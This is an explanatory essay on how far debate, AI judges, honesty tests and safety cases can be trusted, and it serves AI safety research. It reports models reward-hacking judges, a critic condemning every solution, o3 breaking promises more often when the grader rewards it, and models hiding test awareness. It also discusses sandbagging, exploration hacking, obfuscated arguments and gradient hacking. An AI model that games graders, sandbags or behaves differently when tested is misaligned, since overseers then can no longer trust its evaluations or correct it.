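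In the baseline, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to correctness. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 74.7 per cent (a PGR of about 0.45), compared with 72.6 per cent for the baseline and 77.3 per cent for a model trained on correct answers.

The two-point gain matters less than accuracy staying near its peak. Developers without an answer key would see only the rising reward, so they wouldn't know when to stop training the baseline model.

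Debate needed careful tuning to get this result. In early trials the critic won nearly every debate by writing at length, which the judge tended to reward. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. They think a critic will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. Developers could notice without an answer key that a critic was winning every debate, but they would need one to confirm that a word limit had made the verdicts reliable again.

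A similar experiment, reported in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026), had a less reassuring outcome. Solutions became more accurate during debate training, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. These results are preliminary and come from one random seed, but they show that a training method can improve the model while making the judge less reliable. Better solutions are therefore not enough to validate the judge's verdicts.

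More rounds of debate may help. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, its verdicts stayed more reliable if the solver could reply to the critic. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) also found that extra rounds reduced overfitting to a judge when researchers selected the outputs the judge rated highest instead of training on its verdicts.

### Good behaviour that depends on the grader

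Training can also change why a model behaves well. One model may keep its promises because its developers want it to, and another because it expects the grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) to reward this. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two behave identically.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only with a certain tool, and each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

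The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Someone who saw only the column where the grader rewards honesty would conclude that training had made o3 more honest. An ordinary honesty test may produce only the results in that column, because a model can easily guess that the testers want honesty.

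Later versions might have absorbed the documents better. To check, the researchers also used documents about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. The versions differed much less when the documents set two of these other parties against each other, so better absorption is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The trend was weak or mixed on some tasks.

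Højmark and colleagues had first tested the method on three models, each trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of the four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. They attribute this to that model's training rather than to the measurement. If the method overstates how much models favour the grader, the comparison between early and late versions is more trustworthy than any single figure.

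### When a model recognises a test

The documents also help keep the model from recognising the test. If the researchers had stated the grader's preference in the prompt, the model might have realised that they were testing it. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that took such a stated preference as a sign of a test and therefore sided with users or OpenAI's leadership instead of the grader.

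Models do not always say when they suspect a test. Bergemann and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 5 can tell tests from real use when asked, but rarely mentions being tested during realistic tests. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that test recognition increasingly affects evaluations that look only at a model's outputs, especially evaluations for deception. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes two dangers. A model that hides a dangerous ability may reach the public without adequate safeguards, and one that hides a bad tendency may get more autonomy than it should.

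A test can provide weaker evidence if the model recognises it. Suppose an honest model passes an honesty test 95 per cent of the time and a dishonest one passes 20 per cent. If we start by thinking the two equally likely, a pass raises the probability that the model is honest to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or 83 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that a dishonest model can recognise this kind of test, in which case it behaves just like an honest one. It will then pass with probability

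0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.7625

and a pass raises the probability of honesty to only 55 per cent. Repeating the test barely helps, because a model that recognises it once will probably recognise it again. However many times in a row the model passes, the probability of honesty cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 0.75), or about 57 per cent.

A failure is still evidence of dishonesty, because the dishonest model now fails 23.75 per cent of the time and the honest one 5 per cent. After one failure, the probability that the model is dishonest is 83 per cent.

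How often models act on such recognition is less certain. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* reports that the models in its experiments acted about the same regardless of what they believed. That is evidence against a large effect in those scenarios, but there could still be one where a model has more to gain by behaving differently.

### Is honesty as hard to fake as ability?

Bergemann and colleagues base their theory on the fact that a capable model can sandbag, but a weak model can't do well on a test that is beyond it. A high score is therefore a lower bound on a model's ability, while a low score may mean either that the model is weak or that it is sandbagging.

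Whether a model benefits from sandbagging depends on what developers do with the scores. In the theory, models have no reason to sandbag if a higher score never leads to tighter limits on what they may do. Developers lose nothing by following this rule if more capable models are also better aligned, since those models should have looser limits anyway. If more capable models are worse aligned, developers would like to limit them more tightly, but a capable model could then avoid the tighter limit by deliberately scoring badly. The theory implies that developers in this second case do just as well with one limit for every model.

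The asymmetry also holds only if the test is sound. A model can score well without having the ability if it has memorised the answers or, like the automated weak-to-strong researchers, found a way to reward-hack the test.

Solving a hard problem shows that a model has at least the ability to solve it, but no test score sets a similar lower bound on honesty, because a capable dishonest model can do everything an honest one would do on the test. In another of their examples, Bergemann and colleagues assume that all the models are equally capable, so any model can give the same answers as any other, whatever their aims.

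A clear lie is usually stronger evidence about a model than a truthful answer, because a dishonest model has a reason to look honest, while an honest one seldom has a reason to look dishonest. But someone still has to check that the lie is real. In *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, OpenAI's o1 appeared to be scheming until the researchers found that their detector had counted an empty file as a violation.

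Truthful answers are better evidence of honesty when the model expects a lower reward for giving them. If a model keeps its promise while believing that the grader rewards breaking it, it isn't doing so to please the grader. This rules out one dishonest motive that ordinary honesty tests leave open. The model could still have others, since it might suspect a test or be trying to win trust for later.

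The same reasoning applies to an AI overseer. If it finds 80 per cent of the planted errors in a set of proofs, it can find at least that share of errors of that kind. The detection rate does not establish whether the overseer is honest enough to report them when it has a reason not to.

### Keeping some measures out of training

One precaution is to reserve some measures for evaluation, so that training can't adapt the model to them directly. Reserving some questions but keeping the same judge is not enough. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards carried over to unseen problems better when they came from a judge than from an answer checker. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. A model that has learned to fool the judge will therefore probably fool it on new questions too.

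Keeping a separate judge out of training is better, but that judge may share the first one's weaknesses. Wang gave a Llama judge some of the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. The answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the larger ones fooled it to some extent. The models in the 2024 experiment never trained on the human reviewers' verdicts either, but training still led them to mislead the reviewers because the automatic reward resembled human judgement.

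*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a reserved judge more directly. The study used one large model as a gold standard to train smaller judges, which were then used to train chat models. The large model scored the results but never supplied the reward.

When the smaller judges scored replies without reasoning first, the scores they gave rose during training while those from the reserved gold-standard judge eventually fell, which revealed the problem. When the smaller judges reasoned first, the chat models also earned very high scores from the gold-standard judge, but some of these models had learned to write replies that impressed judges without doing what the user had asked. One of them also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, and beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 per cent of creative-writing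 comparisons.

The gold standard was not fully independent, because the reasoning judges had learned from its explanations as well as its scores. The experiment also shows the limits of validating a judge on a fixed set of answers. The two kinds of trained judge agreed with the gold standard about equally on such a set, but had very different effects in training. Liu and colleagues found what had gone wrong by reading the replies, which would not work on tasks where people can't recognise a bad answer.

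A measure can quickly lose its value once developers train against it. In Wang's experiment, the weakest judges reached a fooled fraction of one half after about 19 steps, or roughly 1,200 graded answers. The most durable pairing would have taken an estimated 192 steps, or about 12,300 answers, to reach that point. These figures come from small models on easy problems, so they show how widely judges can vary rather than how long any judge will last in practice.

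A measure also loses value when developers use it only to choose between models, without training on its scores. Suppose an audit wrongly passes 10 per cent of deceptive models, and a company keeps retraining until one passes. If every version is deceptive and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The eventual pass is therefore much weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt would have been.

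A larger audit can reduce passes due to luck, but not passes due to a weakness in the audit that retraining happens to find. Developers can limit both by deciding in advance how many attempts to allow and by reporting the failures along with the pass. But a failed audit is also the most useful guide to what needs fixing, and each time developers use it that way, the next pass becomes weaker evidence.

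## How could the evidence be combined into a case for trusting a method?

A company that has run all these tests may have accuracy figures from checkable tasks, detection rates for planted faults and an audit that its model passed on the third attempt. It still has to decide whether to rely on the method's verdicts. Michael Kane's 1990 report, *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, provides a way to connect this kind of evidence to a decision. Kane defines an interpretation of a test as an argument that leads from scores to statements or actions. Investigators validate the interpretation by evaluating how plausible the argument is.

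*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to the approach, starts with the decision that someone wants to defend. The people who will rely on the scores state the claims that the decision depends on, then collect evidence about those claims. Kane divides the argument into four inferences:

- Scoring leads from an observed performance to a score.
- Generalisation leads from that score to performance across the whole range of test tasks.
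- Extrapolation leads from performance on tests to performance in real life.
- The last inference, which Kane calls implications, leads from there to a decision.

Evidence for one inference can't make up for missing evidence for another. For example, *Validation of educational assessments* lists agreement between raters as evidence for generalisation, so ten judges who agree about test questions tell us little about extrapolation, even if their errors are independent.

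### An example: using debate to find faulty proofs

Suppose mathematicians want to look for errors in the October manuscripts that have no complete Lean certificate. They hold a debate about each one before a weaker model, and begin with the manuscripts that the judge rejects. Their argument might look like this:

| Inference | What it assumes | Possible evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
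| Scoring | The verdict reflects the arguments about the proof | The judge rejects a proof after someone plants an error in it | The judge rewards fluent writing |
| Generalisation | Other debaters and judges would reach similar verdicts on similar proofs | Repeated debates about certified proofs and faulty copies of them | The verdicts depend on one model's habits |
| Extrapolation | The judge is about as accurate on manuscripts without certificates | Verdicts recorded before someone completes a certificate or finds an error | Manuscripts lack certificates because they are harder |
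| Decision | Reading the rejected manuscripts first uncovers errors sooner | Rejected manuscripts contain errors much more often than approved ones | People stop reading the approved manuscripts |

Suppose the evidence suggests that the judge approves 90 per cent of sound proofs and 20 per cent of faulty ones, and that 40 of 400 manuscripts are faulty. The judge will reject 32 faulty manuscripts and 36 sound ones, and approve 8 faulty and 324 sound. Nearly half of the rejected manuscripts contain an error, compared with about one in 40 of those approved, so the mathematicians are right to start with the rejected ones.

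A journal that published every approved manuscript unread would need a different argument. The debates and their error rates would be the same, but the last inference would fail because eight faulty proofs would enter the literature and other people would build on them.

### Safety cases

AI developers have a similar tool, the safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The writers start with a claim about that use and break it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. They also record possible defeaters, or reasons a claim might be false. Kane's four inferences could be the first division of such a case. Pfau's *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* presents safety cases as a middle way between relying on tests, which can't cover every situation in advance, and proving that a model always obeys a specification,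 which seems too hard.

In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI sketched a safety case for an AI agent trained through debate. The agent would do AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers would give it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, take out something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. The case depends on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better with another strategy.
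2. At such an equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small share of cases.
3. Its error rate stays that low in use, because training continues.
4. A system that errs this rarely can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

All four claims have to be true for the case to hold. If each has a 90 per cent chance of being true and the chances are independent, the case holds with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Without independence, the probability could be anywhere from 60 to 90 per cent. It is highest when the claims all fail together, because their 10 per cent chances of failure then overlap completely instead of adding up. But when separate tests of a single claim tend to be wrong together, their combined results are less convincing.

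### Can theory supply the missing link?

Most safety cases would use an answer key to support the second claim. UK AISI replaces the key with a hypothetical procedure called M, which would write out every possible argument and counterargument and have a simulated human judge rule on every branch. Nobody could run M in practice. A real debate follows only one branch, but skilled debaters choose it by anticipating how the others would go. Similarly, one game of Go is evidence of who the better player is, although it follows only one of the possible sequences of moves.

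Developers would then need a mathematical proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and reasons to think that M's answers are true. This improves on extrapolating from experiments, because a proof also covers questions that nobody can check. But M relies on human judgement at the end of every branch, and UK AISI expects good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure. In subjects without known answers, researchers can do little more than look for biases they already know about.

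The theory therefore shifts the problem of the missing criterion to smaller questions. The people at the ends of the branches don't have to decide whether a model is safe, but they may still have to answer fuzzy questions, such as how relevant one experiment is to that decision. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking up a question is still useful if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

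The proof also has gaps. A debater might win with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate even if both know it is there. The protocol that UK AISI had in mind should avoid this, but only for stable problems. Irving, who first proposed debate, thinks that oversight experiments since the original work have been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, so their absence from published results is weak evidence that they don't occur.

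Another problem is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. A debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Training would then appear to have converged when a better strategy was still available. UK AISI did not know how to rule this out, and concluded that the whole argument "isn't that strong with current techniques".

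### Assuming that people are wrong only so often

A debater could learn to steer the debate towards people's systematic errors. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to tolerate some of them. Let H(x) be the answer people give to question x, and let μ be a distribution that determines how likely each question is to come up. The assumption is

Pr(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, when x is drawn from μ

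If ε is 0.01, people are wrong on at most 1 per cent of questions drawn from μ. Nobody has to know which ones.

In the debate, Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. An extra rule lets Bob declare some human answers mistaken and replace them with whatever he likes, for up to a share ε of the questions in μ. If Alice can still win, her argument does not depend on any small set of answers that people might have got wrong. With unlimited computing power, she can win exactly when such an argument exists.

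Bob can't write out an objection for every possible question, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever the debate calls for a human answer, Cliff decides whether to reject it. He always starts from the same saved state, so he can't change his policy midway. Developers can try Cliff on a sample of questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance about where the debate will go.

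### Which questions does ε refer to?

Irving considers the protocol misleading until someone specifies the distribution μ. There are at least two candidates, and they could be very different. One is the natural distribution, meaning the questions people normally receive. Another is the distribution of questions that trained debaters end up asking people.

Suppose people would answer 10,000 of a million ordinary questions wrongly, an error rate of 1 per cent. Debaters have learned to base their arguments on unusual questions, and one debate depends on 200 of them, all from among those 10,000. Every human answer in that debate is wrong, even though people still meet the 1 per cent standard on ordinary questions, so nobody could have predicted the failure from a long record of good human judgement.

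Developers may not know the natural distribution, so they could instead use the debaters' own questions, which they can observe directly. But people have no track record on strange questions that arise only in debates between AI systems, and further training could change the questions again. As Irving acknowledges, the limit of ε is still an assumption whichever distribution developers choose.

### Can anyone measure ε?

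Irving wanted assumptions about people that researchers could verify by experiment. Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, objected that ε doesn't meet this standard. To measure how often people are wrong, researchers need the right answers, and they don't have them for many of the questions that matter.

Dai also asked how many true statements would survive Bob's objections. Dai's analogy replaces the human judges with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops. Only a tiny share of all programs have any bearing on this one, so Bob can reject every relevant answer from the oracle and stay within his limit. Alice then loses unless she can prove the answer without the oracle. Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob gets to choose his objections after seeing the question. In the version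 with Cliff, the question does come first. The protocol might therefore protect developers from human error but reject most true statements.

Irving replied that people can sometimes reach more accurate answers with more resources, such as a larger team of experts and more time. If developers also know μ, which Irving concedes is hard, they can compare the quick answers with the careful ones and learn something about ε. Suppose a team re-examines 1,000 answers and overturns 30, which suggests an error rate of 3 per cent. If the team shares the original judges' mistake on another 20 questions, the true rate is 5 per cent, but the team can't detect the difference from the comparison. More time and expertise would not have corrected the mistaken belief in the aether that physicists shared in 1880.

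Irving's other reply was that developers could raise ε until the method stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This gives the largest safety margin that still leaves a usable method, but it doesn't show that the margin exceeds people's actual error rate. Irving said that the option "isn't amazing", but expected developers to have to do something similar for many safety settings that reduce a system's usefulness. The procedure is a reasonable way to choose a setting, but it provides very little evidence for a safety case, because developers would arrive at the same ε whether people were wrong on one question in a thousand or one in five.

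A single number also hides differences between kinds of error. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that tired or rushed people tend to make fairly random mistakes, while people who are being manipulated make predictable ones. Predictable mistakes are more useful to a trained debater.

### What happens when developers combine many studies?

Since no single argument is conclusive, developers could combine several. UK AISI hopes that independent arguments could together make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that developers will be able to tell how independent their arguments are.

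Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does most of the research on whether the next generation is safe. The research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the agent, and it helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, but argue that the assessments could still be badly wrong.

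Every study measures a proxy. If people systematically misjudge how much the proxies reveal, agents trained on people's approval will learn the same misjudgement, and reviewers will tend to miss it. Agents may later invent their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in one would affect all the research that relied on it.

The assessment can also be wrong even when every study is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten may rely on the same theory of agents' behaviour, the persona selection model. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong at once, and the true probability of scheming is much higher than estimated.

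Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, such as reliance on the same technique for reading a model's internal states. Others are hidden in the agents' common training or their reviewers' common biases, and comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal them. Suppose papers A and B each have an even chance of being flawed, independently of each other, and C is flawed if and only if exactly one of them is. Any two of the papers will look unrelated, even though the number of flawed papers is always zero or two.

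The pattern can also change suddenly. A new agent might learn to manipulate its own training, which is called gradient hacking. Every study that had assumed this was impossible would then become unreliable at once.

### Ten tests and one assumption

A calculation with invented figures shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose developers run ten tests on an oversight method. A valid method passes each test with probability 0.9, and an invalid one with probability 0.45. A pass is therefore twice as likely if the method is valid, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 2. If the tests are independent, ten passes have a ratio of

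(0.9 / 0.45)¹⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

A developer who was initially 50 per cent sure that the method was valid should now be 99.9 per cent sure.

Now suppose all ten tests depend on one assumption, such as that the system under test doesn't recognise them. There is a 10 per cent chance that the assumption is false, in which case an invalid method passes each test as easily as a valid one. The chance that an invalid method passes all ten is then

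0.9 × 0.45¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

A valid method passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349. The likelihood ratio is 0.349/0.035, or about 10, and the developer should be only 91 per cent sure that the method is valid.

Running more tests of the same kind hardly helps. Five passes already give a ratio of 7.8, and no number of passes can raise it above 10. Examining the assumption is much more effective. If developers can show that it has only a 5 per cent chance of being false, the same ten passes give a ratio of nearly 20. They could also design five of the tests to depend on a different assumption, with an independent 10 per cent chance of being false. Ten passes would then give a ratio of 7.8 × 7.8, or about 61.

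The calculation depends almost entirely on the 10 per cent probability that the assumption fails, and the tests can't measure that probability. At 1 per cent, the ratio would be 91. Developers have to estimate the probability themselves, and their estimates will be imprecise and may be systematically wrong. If nobody has noticed the assumption, developers would use the figure of 1,024.

Bowkis and colleagues discuss several partial remedies. Safety engineers have proposed Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record which pieces of evidence depend on one another, but these can include only the dependencies that people know about. Developers could base the assessment on a few key studies, but if an agent chooses the studies, developers have to trust its choice. Agents could also write a few new studies that summarize the findings of a large body of research. Developers would score these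 by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read, but an error shared by all the original studies would carry over into the new ones.

Current debate protocols don't solve this problem. In most of them, the debaters break a claim into steps that logically imply it. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues find no existing protocol that handles this satisfactorily.

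Their argument is about what could happen, and they don't measure how strongly errors in real alignment studies are correlated. AI judges make many of the same mistakes, which is a reason to expect that AI researchers will too. Human researchers also share assumptions, and physics has survived many shared errors because later experiments exposed them. In alignment research, however, an over-optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

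### Could any case be enough for a superhuman system?

Irving, who has since left AISI to become chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, debated this subject in August 2026 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent sceptic. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky opened by saying that aligning superhuman AI was probably beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, had earlier argued that anyone who builds superintelligence with anything like current methods should expect human extinction.

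The two sides disagree partly about how much tests on today's systems can reveal about superhuman ones. As Bowkis and colleagues explain, researchers can reliably test alignment techniques only on models weaker than people. Their misbehaviour is often easy to catch, because such models may write down what they intend to do. In the example of the ten tests, the shared assumption might be that stronger systems will fail in similar ways. Someone who gives this assumption a 50 per cent chance of being false gets a likelihood ratio of 2 from ten passes. At 90 per cent, the ratio is 1.1, which is almost no evidence. An optimist and a sceptic can therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about the system, and passing another such test will not bring them closer.

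RESI, an institute that wants to make superintelligence safe by design, similarly considers tests crucial for finding failures but unable to establish that whole classes of problem are absent. It takes cryptography as its model, where researchers turned vague ideas into exact definitions and then built mechanisms whose guarantees they could analyse. The debate safety case is a weaker version of this approach, since tests would mainly have to show that training had reached the equilibrium, and theory would support the rest of the argument.

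The Alignment Research Center is pursuing another theoretical approach. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a hoped-for method that would estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from the structure of the algorithm a model has learned, without needing any examples of the failure. This could help a great deal with failures too rare or dangerous to observe. However, the estimate also requires a description of the inputs the model will receive, so developers would face much the same difficulty as Irving did with μ.

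Both sides of the disagreement include people who are worried. Irving thinks governments should be slowing the race to superintelligence now, and ideally would have begun earlier, according to Reed, who interviewed him for the podcast 80,000 Hours. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, says that companies' risk assessment is probably not mature enough to detect when things start to go wrong. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, and hopes that AI systems will work out a solution during a period of very rapid progress. That is close to the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, but it leaves less time to find mistakes.

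The sceptics currently have the stronger argument on whether such a case exists, since the most detailed public sketch has gaps that its creators describe as serious. Whether one could exist is a separate question. Superhuman debaters would not in themselves weaken a proof about debate, but the proof's assumptions about human judges might no longer hold.

### How much evidence is enough?

Few decisions need a case that would satisfy Yudkowsky. Suppose relying on a valid method brings a benefit B, and relying on an invalid one causes a loss L. On average, relying on the method is worthwhile if

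(prior odds that it is valid) × (likelihood ratio) > L / B

With even prior odds and a likelihood ratio of 10, a developer can rely on the method when the harm from a mistake would be less than ten times the benefit. This evidence may be enough for choosing which proofs to read first. If the harm would be 10,000 times the benefit, even ten independent passes would not be enough.

The loss from an error depends heavily on whether people can reverse it. Suppose an undetected bug causes a loss of 100 times the value of a good code change, but engineers notice 95 per cent of bugs early and fix them, which limits the loss to 2 times that value. The expected loss per bug is then 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.9, so a likelihood ratio of 10 is now sufficient. But the 95 per cent figure needs its own evidence, because engineers can't estimate it from the bugs they noticed, and a model trained to satisfy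 reviewers may produce fewer noticeable bugs.

Reversible uses also produce more evidence, because people can compare verdicts with what happens later. UK AISI designed its data centre partly for this reason. It calls a setting low-stakes if a few decisions can do only a little damage, so that developers have time to correct the system through further training. It also assumes, pessimistically, that every error does as much harm as possible, as if the system were a highly competent schemer. The case then depends on how many bad actions a serious act of sabotage would take.

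An average error rate may not be enough to rule out sabotage. Suppose sabotage takes 50 bad actions and the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run. If the error rate is 1 per cent and errors are independent, the agent would make about ten errors per run and practically never reach 50. But the average would also be 1 per cent if the agent made no errors in nine runs and 100 in the tenth. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for errors to build up from one run to the next, but it doesn't prevent them from clustering within a run.

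In a high-stakes setting, the third and fourth claims of the safety case fail, because one error could be catastrophic and further training would come too late. Testing can't easily make up for this. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails catastrophically in fewer than one decision in a million, developers would need about three million decisions without such a failure, all typical of real use. A system that could recognise high-stakes situations might pass every trial and fail later. UK AISI suggests screening many possible actions before the system takes any of them, and hopes that the errors left after successful training would mostly be harmless. It says it is far from confident in these ideas.

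Low-stakes work can also feed into high-stakes decisions. The agent in the data centre has little direct power over the outside world, but the papers it sends out may be about how to make the next model safe. In the sketch, a paper must survive several debates to be accepted, but those debates could all miss the same mistake. If people then relied on that paper to release a more powerful model, resetting the data centre would no longer correct the error.
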